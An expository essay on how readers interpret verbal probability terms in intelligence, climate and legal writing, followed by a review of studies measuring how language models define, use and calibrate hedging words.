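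A few days later, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own figure was 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had not noticed that they were using the same phrase for different odds, and Kent wondered whether they had done the same in the 28 estimates before it.

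### How far readings differ

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early CIA article by Wark, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. Later research shows a similar pattern. Fore compares two reviews of studies that asked people to turn words into percentages. Michael Theil's 2002 review gives the lowest and highest averages from separate studies. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's 1990 review pools its studies into one average for each word.

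| Word | Range of study averages (Theil) | Pooled average (Mosteller and Youtz) |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 79–87% | 85% |
| Probable | 65–75% | 69% |
| Likely | 63–77% | 69% |
| Possible | 27–55% | 37% |
| Unlikely | 14–31% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 9–28% | 8% |
| Rare or rarely | 5–14% | 7% |

Individuals differ much more than these averages do, even among professional forecasters. Ruth Beyth-Marom asked Israeli forecasters about probability words in Hebrew, and their figures for "likely" ranged from 42% to 81%. One put "nearly certain" at 76%, and another put "very low chance" at 23%. In a study of financial analysts, "unlikely" ranged from 5% to 45% and "fair chance" from 18% to 66%.

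Most people use each probability word consistently, so they have no reason from their own experience to suspect that others use it differently. David Budescu, a psychologist who has studied these words since the 1980s, calls this an "illusion of communication".

"Possible" also has two ordinary meanings. In the first, it covers everything between impossible and certain. Kent's example is a race in which any of ten horses can possibly win, including one with three legs. In the second, it means a low chance, perhaps below 40%, 30% or 20%. An average interpretation of 37% may therefore match what few readers actually understand. Adding adjectives, as Kent's board did with "serious", makes the word even less clear. Kent's rule was to use "possible" without any modifier, and only when analysts could not estimate the odds.

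### Context and wording

Readers also attach a higher number to the same word when the event it describes has a higher base rate, the psychologists' term for how often an event usually happens. In an example that Fore quotes, people give a "likely" snowfall a higher probability in December than in October.

This can be a sensible way to use a forecast. Suppose a reader thinks that snow falls on half of December days and a tenth of October days, and she treats "likely" as evidence that makes the odds of snow four times as high. She will then put the chance of snow at 80% in December and about 31% in October. But if the forecaster already allowed for the season when choosing the word, the reader has counted the season twice. A client who believes that the IRS usually loses cases like his could make the same mistake with a tax opinion.

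In a 2011 experiment by Adam Harris and Adam Corner, people gave the same probability words higher numbers when the outcome was worse. Fore cites a related survey of jurors, in which more than half said that a sexual offender with a stated 1% chance of reoffending was "likely" to do so. They may have been judging whether the danger was great enough to act on rather than how probable it was, but someone who heard only "likely" could not have known that.

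People disagree more about the meaning of negative probability words than positive ones. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 people to interpret sentences from American intelligence reports. The standard deviation of their estimates, a measure of spread, was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" but 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This may be because people remember events that happened more easily than events that did not, so they get less practice with low probabilities.

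Two phrases can also lead to different decisions even when readers give them the same number. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help, and others read that its success was "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many endorsed the treatment after reading the first phrase, although a separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability. The first phrase points towards success rather than failure, unlike the second, and a percentage alone does not show this difference.

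### The published scales

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to give probability words fixed meanings. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and chose five broad ranges between certainty and impossibility.

Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls and wanted it printed in the back of every estimate, but others laughed at it. Kent called his strongest opponents "poets". They valued phrases such as "may well" and thought he was giving ordinary language a false precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers were poets too and would miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chose it. He also doubted that anyone would tell the director of the CIA that his latest revision used a forbidden phrase.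 He gave up on a fixed vocabulary and settled for persuading individual colleagues.

ODNI made its numerical scale compulsory for American intelligence analysts in 2015. Resistance continued, and that same year the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to put percentages in their reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has a scale, which it prints in its reports.

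The table compares these scales with UK Defence Intelligence's scale as of 2019, which Fore gives, and the scale in NATO's intelligence doctrine, which *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces.

| Term | Kent | ODNI | UK Defence Intelligence | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 90–100% | – | Over 99% |
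| Very likely, highly likely | – | 80–95% | 70–85% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 60–90% | Over 66% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | – | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | 25–50% | – | – |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 10–40% | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
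| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | – | – | Under 1% |

An 88% chance is "almost certain" on Kent's scale, "very likely" on ODNI's and only "likely" on NATO's and the IPCC's. The British scale has no word for it. A 30% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst but a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The British usage is close to the American tax phrase "realistic possibility of success", which means about a one-in-three chance. Anyone who adopts a scale therefore has to tell readers which one.

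The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike the others. Its "likely" covers everything above 66%, including a 99% chance, just as Wood treats the confidence levels of tax opinions as minimums. Wintle and colleagues point out that most people would assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. Overlapping ranges also make a calibration audit (a check of how often past statements at each level proved true) less informative. If 97% of an author's "likely" statements came true, he could be badly underconfident while still following the IPCC's scale.

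Such scales leave out the strength of the evidence, which ODNI has analysts rate separately as a confidence level. That level can depend on the logic of the argument, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, which new facts would change their minds. The IPCC also publishes confidence levels alongside its likelihood terms.

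A confidence rating without an explanation is little better than an unexplained hedge. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate proved badly wrong. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 an earlier version of ODNI's rules required analysts to explain the basis for each confidence level.

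### Whether readers follow a scale

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports the first of several experiments on the IPCC's probability terms. The researchers recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button to consult the IPCC's scale. The rest saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence. All of them estimated what probability the IPCC's authors had intended.

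When the text did not include the numerical ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions, and most of these were too close to 50%. A quarter of readers took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90%, to mean less than 70%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the text included the ranges, 41% of estimates fell outside the definitions, and the medians dropped to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

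Some of the trouble with the negative terms may have come from the sentences they appeared in. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote several, producing double negatives such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

The experiment also tested narrower ranges as a way to show how good the evidence is. Some readers saw ranges narrower than the official ones, and their own ranges narrowed too, from 32 to 19 percentage points for "likely". Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors write "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another with stronger support. A tax adviser could show the strength of the authorities in the same way.

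*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a larger, international test of the same idea, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group read eight IPCC sentences with the scale available separately, and the other read them with the range beside each probability word. The table shows how many estimates matched the IPCC's meaning.

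| Term | IPCC's meaning | Range available separately | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

The ranges helped most with the extreme terms, where they roughly doubled the share of correct readings. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers had taken "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the ranges also made readers of different languages agree more closely, which matters for an international report because translated terms do not always keep their meaning. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did, and varied more among themselves. Even with the range printed, most readers worldwide still gave an estimate outside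 it.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with ODNI's scale and compared more ways of presenting it. Their 924 volunteers, just over half of them Australian, each read eight sentences and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the analysts meant.

| How readers saw the scale | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
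| Not at all | 59% | 32% |
| Full table, one click away | 64% | 39% |
| Range appears when the pointer rests on the word | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets beside the word | 82% | 66% |

Overlap compares the reader's whole range with the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

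The clickable table had little effect, largely because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those who had it opened it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. People who used it still did worse than those who saw the range in brackets. An organization that publishes its scale in an appendix should expect most readers to rely on their own definitions.

Readers did much better with ODNI's scale than with the IPCC's, even when they saw no numbers. One reason is that ODNI's definitions are closer to ordinary usage. People who saw "likely" without context put it at about 75%, which is within ODNI's range. The subject matter may also have contributed, since some earlier studies found that readers' views about climate change affected how they interpreted the IPCC's words.

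Mandel and Irwin then tested whether the word adds anything when its range is also given. They gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a fictional report about 1,000 displaced civilians. After seeing NATO's scale, each person read a forecast that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die. One group saw only the word "likely" or "unlikely", another saw the word with its range, and a third saw only the range.

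Of the people who had seen the full scale and then read only the word, 40% gave a best estimate inside NATO's range. The figure was 69% for the other two groups, so adding the word to the range made no detectable difference. The people who read only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and 23% of them answered exactly 50%, compared with no more than 6% in the groups that saw numbers. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people do not connect these words with numbers at all. The wording of the forecast may also have encouraged answers of 50%, because "half" was the only proportion in the words-only version.

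Describing the outcome as survival or death made no measurable difference to how well readers in the experiment distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". The experiment therefore did not confirm that positive wording helps readers tell probabilities apart.

These results show clearly that printing the range helps, but they do not show how much it improves understanding, because a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" and has to say what the author meant can simply copy a number from the brackets. None of these experiments tested whether people made better decisions. Even with the range printed, 18% of the estimates in Wintle's study and 31% in Mandel and Irwin's fell outside the range the reader had just seen.

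Organizations could also change the definitions to suit their readers. Budescu and his colleagues based a revised scale on what Americans ordinarily mean by the four IPCC terms. In one version that Fore reproduces, "very likely" starts at 80% and "likely" covers 50–80%. When they applied the revised definitions to answers from British and Australian readers who had not seen the new scale, the share of correct readings rose from 26% to about 40%. Printing the IPCC's ranges in the text produced about the same gain.

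Part of this improvement is automatic, because a wider range includes more answers. Redefining "very likely" as anything over 80% would also prevent readers from telling an 81% finding from a 95% one. But organizations that don't test their definitions can choose ones that readers badly misunderstand. In 1998 a European Commission committee recommended that drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affected 1–10% of patients. When researchers tested the wording, people thought a "common" side effect would occur in 45% of patients. Later versions of the guidelines dropped the prescribed terms.

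### Words against numbers

If readers rely mostly on the numerical range, writers could leave out the words, but few do. In a study that Mandel and Irwin cite, the US National Weather Service used words for 99.9% of the probability forecasts in its tweets. Other studies have found that people generally prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers.

Numbers can preserve distinctions that a short list of words removes. Suppose Baker writes equal numbers of opinions at 65% and 85%, and both figures prove accurate. If he states the percentages, his average Brier score is 0.1775. On NATO's scale, both kinds of opinion are "likely". A reader who takes the middle of that range, 75%, is right on average, but the score worsens to 0.1875 because the word hides which of Baker's positions are stronger. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a 2018 study by Jeffrey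 Friedman and colleagues that Fore cites, used a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to show that rounding forecasts to match common verbal scales made them less accurate.

Rounding a probability to a word loses nothing useful if the forecaster cannot tell 65% from 85%, but if only words are allowed, no one can check whether the forecaster can. The loss can be especially serious for small risks. If "remote" means anything up to 10%, a reader cannot distinguish a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a one-in-a-million chance, although only the first might justify an expensive precaution.

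Vague words also protect the people who use them. Fore notes this self-serving reason for avoiding numbers but takes several better reasons seriously.

The first is false precision, which Rothman also raised. A numerical range reduces this danger, and Fore thinks sophisticated clients already know that legal predictions are subjective. Words are also useful when several experts have to sign the same statement. If one IPCC author thinks the chance is 70% and another thinks it is 85%, both can honestly accept "likely". However, Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' opinions do, so the word can exaggerate the authors' disagreement.

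Another concern is that many people struggle with numbers. Fore cites evidence that about half of Americans cannot accurately calculate a tip, and that almost a quarter of the college-educated do not know which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the highest risk. Percentages can mislead more capable readers too, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. But replacing numbers with words does not clearly help people who struggle with numbers. In both Wintle's and Mandel and Irwin's experiments, the interpretations of people with lower numeracy matched the official scale less closely. The readers who answered 50% in Mandel and Irwin's study were no less numerate than the rest.

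Ease of use is a stronger argument for words, because writers will not keep to a system they dislike. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit led by Alan Barnes at first resisted numbers, especially percentages, which they feared would look like scientific measurements. From 2004 to 2011 Barnes had them add a score out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to his account, as related by Wintle and colleagues, the staff grew used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their judgments.

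The scores also made it possible to audit calibration. Mandel and Barnes did this with the unit's forecasts and found good calibration, with a tendency towards underconfidence. But a fixed scale does not guarantee an audit. ODNI requires American agencies to review their reports against its standards, which include accuracy, but its directive does not require them to count how often judgments at each level come true.

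Such an audit tests how accurately the writers use the phrases, but not how readers interpret them. An agency whose "very likely" forecasts come true 90% of the time would pass even if most of its readers thought the phrase meant 70%. Someone would also have to survey the readers or print the range beside every forecast.

### A scale for legal writing

Fore proposes a scale for ordinary legal advice, for which most lawyers have no agreed terms. He chose words that lawyers already use and based the ranges on the reviews and scales described above. He left out "should", because it can mean what a court ought to do, and "good chance", because it mixes probability with desirability. For example, a 10% chance of recovery may be "good" for a patient who would otherwise die. The last column of the table shows roughly where the tax levels would fall on his scale.

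| Fore's term | Range | Tax levels with similar figures |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90–100% | Will |
| Very likely | 75–90% | Should |
| Likely | 60–75% | Should |
| More likely than not | 50–60% | More likely than not, if only just |
| Unlikely | 20–50% | Substantial authority, realistic possibility, most figures for reasonable basis |
| Very unlikely | 10–20% | Lower figures for reasonable basis, higher figures for not frivolous |
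| Almost no chance | 0–10% | Frivolous, lower figures for not frivolous |

The scale has four steps above 50% and three below. Fore accepts this imbalance because "more likely than not" has no common opposite. As a result, "unlikely" covers a range of 30 points, although he expects readers to place the word nearer 20–30%. He advises lawyers to print the range each time they use a term, as in "likely (a 60–75% probability)", rather than in a footnote.

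Fore's ranges come mostly from studies in other fields, and he asks researchers to test how lawyers and clients interpret the words in legal advice. His scale also conflicts with tax law in two places. In a tax opinion, "more likely than not" means any chance above 50%, so a position at 80% qualifies, but on Fore's scale the phrase stops at 60%. A position at 40% would be "unlikely" on his scale, although by the usual figures it has substantial authority. A client who read only the word "unlikely" might give up a deduction it could have claimed without disclosing the position or risking the understatement penalty.

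## What language models mean by their hedges

A law firm that adopts Fore's scale can agree that "likely" means 60–75%, but a language model learned the word from the writing of many people who used it in different ways, and there is usually no published scale for how the model uses it.

Suppose a user asks a model whether the company in the earlier example can deduct its whole settlement payment this year, and the model replies that it is "likely". The user asks what percentage "likely" means, and the model gives 75%. The user then asks the original question 20 more times, and 19 replies agree with the first. Later, someone checks a large sample of the model's "likely" answers on tax law and finds that 55% are correct.

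Each of these invented figures measures something different, so they do not contradict each other. The 75% is the model's translation of the word. The 19 out of 20 is its internal confidence, measured by something other than its wording. The 55% is its accuracy. A hedge is faithful if it matches the internal confidence and calibrated if it matches the accuracy. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in separate studies.

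### The number a model gives a word

The simplest way to test what a model means by a hedge is to ask it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models and asked each model ten times for a number between 0 and 100. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Llama 3 8B. The researchers compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

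On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost the same as people's. Their numbers for the other words were somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models' numbers also differed from each other most for this word, perhaps because it has two ordinary meanings.

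Models treat opposite terms more symmetrically than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them would add up to 100, but people's averages add up to only 85.

| Pair | Models' total | People's total |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

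Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the word represents in the model's answer. The warning assumes that a model uses "unlikely" in its own answers for the same probabilities it gives when asked to define the word, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers did test whether each model's definitions were consistent in both directions. They gave a model a random number, such as 72, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If it answered 80, the error was 8 points. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

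Some error is unavoidable because a short list of phrases cannot represent every number. A model that gives only *k* different numbers in the second step will be off by at least 25/*k* points on average. With five evenly spaced numbers, for example, each covers a 20-point range, and the average distance from the middle of that range is 5 points. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

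| Model | Different numbers given | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The large models therefore have fairly stable definitions. Four of the smaller ones did worse than always answering 50, and the researchers could not distinguish Mistral 7B's answers from chance.

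Asking for an explanation as well as a number made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's. It also caused some strange errors. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano's explanation led it to give "impossible" a probability of 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the text of the prompt.

All these results come from bare words and one fixed set of instructions. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 probability words into short passages and compared the probabilities the models gave with those from a survey of 123 people. In this early version, GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the words and GPT-4 on 12. The final version, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, reports significant differences for 13 of the 17,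 according to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account from the researchers' university. GPT-4 often put "likely" near four-fifths, while people put it at about two-thirds. Models and people agreed closely on phrases such as "almost certain".

GPT-3.5 often matched people better than GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 is the more capable model. When Tang and colleagues switched the prompt from English to Chinese, GPT-4's median figure for "we doubt" moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65.

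They also tested whether GPT-4 could use data to choose a suitable word for a probability. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and asked how likely it was that the next one would be below 99. The choices ranged from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than chance on such questions, but it often chose the same expression when the probability increased.

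### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A model that summarizes a tax opinion has to report the adviser's confidence, whatever its training suggests about the law. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can separate a speaker's confidence from what their own training suggests. They began with statements that nobody could check. For example, they told the models that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked what probability Maria had in mind. Seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than the average person did.

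The researchers then used trivia statements that were plainly true or false. They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. People's answers changed little, but the six best models gave the same phrases numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. In a second test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models showed gaps of 6 to 17 points.

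The same thing can happen in ordinary writing. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but when the claim was that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link.

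The second headline does not report what the passage said, though many readers would prefer it because the claim about vaccines is false. A model summarizing Baker's opinion could similarly weaken his "likely" if its training favoured the IRS's reading of the statute, and the client would not know whose doubt the summary expressed. The models in this study are now old, and the researchers did not test them on legal documents.

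### Measuring internal confidence

Judging whether a hedge is faithful requires another measure of how sure the model is. One comes from the probabilities that a model calculates for each piece of text as it writes. These take little computation to use, but they are often unavailable to outsiders and can be misleading. A model may be sure that a payment is deductible but give a low probability to any particular sentence saying so, because it could express the same conclusion in many ways.

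Outsiders can instead ask the same question repeatedly and see how far the answers agree. This works with any model but takes more computation, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned the wrong filing deadline, 20 out of 20 answers may agree on it. High internal confidence therefore doesn't mean an answer is well founded.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 ways to estimate confidence from a model's output alone. None was best in every setting, though methods that combined several signals usually did well. They warn that a model's stated confidence, in words or numbers, may reflect a communication style learned in training.

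### Whether hedges are faithful

Earlier studies of faithful hedging compared a model's internal confidence with how certain its words sound to people, and found a poor match. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) applied an easier test by checking whether a model uses its hedges consistently. If a model consistently used "perhaps" to mean it was almost sure, a reader could learn to interpret it that way, just as a client could learn to read Clark's "100%" as 90%.

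The researchers told each model to answer briefly and express its uncertainty in words, with at most one hedge per sentence. They then collected 20 more answers to the same question, and another model judged whether each was consistent with the original sentence. A contradiction counted as 1, an answer that did not settle the matter as 0.5, and a consistent answer as 0. The model's internal confidence in the sentence is 1 minus the average of these scores.

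For example, suppose a model writes, "I think the film's director was Agnès Varda." Of the 20 further answers, 14 agree, two do not settle the matter and four name someone else. The internal confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20, or 0.75. If the model uses "I think" in two other sentences, with internal confidence of 0.65 and 0.40, the average for "I think" is 0.60. Liu and Cohan calculated this average for every hedge that a model used at least ten times, and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

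They did this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, covering subjects such as general knowledge, science and detecting false claims. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

A hedge's average predicted the model's internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to science questions could therefore badly misread the word in its answers about films.

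Part of the reason is that the averages depend on how difficult the questions are. For several models, including GPT-5, the internal confidence behind the same hedge tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems much steadier, with an error that rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. But its average internal confidence was also very similar for different hedges. If every hedge went with an internal confidence of about 0.9, a reader could guess 0.9 each time and usually be nearly right, but would learn nothing from the choice of hedge. Adams's constant 70% has the same fault. Across the 13 models, average internal confidence varied little between hedges, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

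A reader might not need exact values if the order of the hedges were reliable, so that "almost certainly" always indicated more confidence than "probably". Liu and Cohan measured how well the order on one set of questions matched the order on another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Most models scored about 0.7 or higher, but much of this came from the difference between sentences with and without a hedge.

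| Model | Agreement in order, with unhedged sentences | Agreement in order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more reliable signal than which hedge it contains. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a scale with several levels. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, is an exception, and the order of its hedges held up just as well without the unhedged sentences.

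Hedges with high average internal confidence also had the largest gaps between how certain they sounded and how confident the model was in each sentence. Liu and Cohan suggest that models use these hedges out of habit, and that hedges with lower average confidence are more likely to express real doubt.

The researchers tried a prompt telling the model that it was highly aware of its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt made hedges match people's interpretations more closely, but in the four models the researchers tested, it worsened the problem by making the averages for different hedges even more alike.

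The study has limits that matter for advice. It used short answers and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or minimized it where turning it off was impossible. A model that reasons at length before answering might choose its hedges more carefully. The study also did not test people, so it does not show that human advisers hedge more consistently across subjects than models do.

### Whether hedges predict correct answers

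A client usually cares more about whether a model's answer is right than about the model's internal confidence. Some evidence suggests that hedges help clients judge this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three measures of confidence in 80 models: hedging language, stated numbers and the probabilities the models assigned to their text. Hedging language tracked correctness best. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

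If hedges carry this information, someone could use a model's record to estimate how likely an answer with each hedge is to be correct. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* with a method called VOCAL. They asked models to express uncertainty in their answers, and gave them examples and a list of hedges. They then graded the answers and searched for the hedge values that best predicted which answers were correct.

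Each hedge has a value *c* between 0 and 1. If an answer contains several hedges, VOCAL averages their values. It then gives the answer a penalty:

penalty = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If *c* is 0.7, the penalty is 0.36 for a correct answer and 1.20 for a wrong one. VOCAL adjusts the values to minimize the average penalty.

In the simplest case, each answer has one hedge, and the best value for that hedge is the share of answers using it that are correct. If a model says "likely" in 50 answers and 35 are correct, the penalty is smallest when *c* is 35/50, or 0.70. This is much like checking how many of Baker's 70% answers came true.

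Some hedges appear too rarely to give a reliable count, so VOCAL also pushes hedges with similar wording towards similar values. For each pair, it adds a penalty of 0.005 × *W* × (*c*₁ − *c*₂)², where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the hedges' values and *W* measures how much their wording overlaps. But hedges with similar wording can have opposite meanings. If the method compares three-letter sequences, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences.

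Duan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. For comparison, they also scored the hedges with a table of 115 expressions based on people's interpretations. They measured discrimination, where 0.5 is again chance. A score of 0.7 means that in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher value 70% of the time.

The human values gave useful results in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they scored 0.41, worse than chance. GPT-4o used more confident wording slightly more often for wrong answers than for right ones. Learned values raised the score to about 0.6.

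VOCAL also beat two measures based on text probabilities in five of six comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, it scored 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1, while the better of the two measures scored 0.567. It often did about as well as methods that need several answers to each question. Values learned from one model also worked on others, with scores of 0.60–0.72, so models hedge in somewhat similar ways. These scores show that hedges are informative, but a user who relied on them would still often trust the wrong answer.

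The learned values themselves are odd. The table shows some of them for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Expression | Learned value for GPT-4o | People's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Can | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

It is hard to believe that every science answer GPT-4o calls "likely" is wrong. The training data included only 300 questions from each set, so the value may be based on only a few answers. The values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which may mean that the researchers rescaled them to fill that range. If so, the numbers would show only the order of the hedges, not how often answers with each hedge are correct.

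GPT-4o was one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues asked to define probability words, and it converted between numbers and words well, with an average error of about 7 points. Yet "very likely" seems to have been a poor sign of accuracy in its science answers. A model can apparently define a phrase as people do without using it that way, so asking a model to define its terms can't replace checking its answers.

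### What is known about newer models

Researchers need months to run and publish such studies, and by then companies have released newer models.

| Study | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE-4 |
| Petridis and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Liu and Cohan | GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Duan and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 |

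None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models, and the trends among older models are too mixed to show what to expect from them. Larger models usually defined words more consistently, and the meanings of their hedges changed less between tasks. But their hedges tended to be harder to tell apart, and GPT-4's definitions were further from people's than GPT-3.5's were.

A simpler question is whether newer models admit when they do not know something. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

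A rate of 60% means that a model guesses wrong on 60% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 60% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 60% of the remaining 40, it gives 24 wrong answers, so 71% of its answers are right. If the second guesses on only 5%, it gives two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. Both models know the same amount, but users can rely much more on the second one's answers.

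A low rate alone does not make a model useful, however. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model could reach 0% by refusing every question. The firm's main score runs from −100 to 100 and gives a model that never answers a 0, so refusing everything does not look like success.

In the same results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but its main score of 43 was one point behind the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra. If the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That would mean it guessed, rather than declining to answer, on roughly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Its score was still near the top because its accuracy was so high.

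Scores have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best scored 13. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

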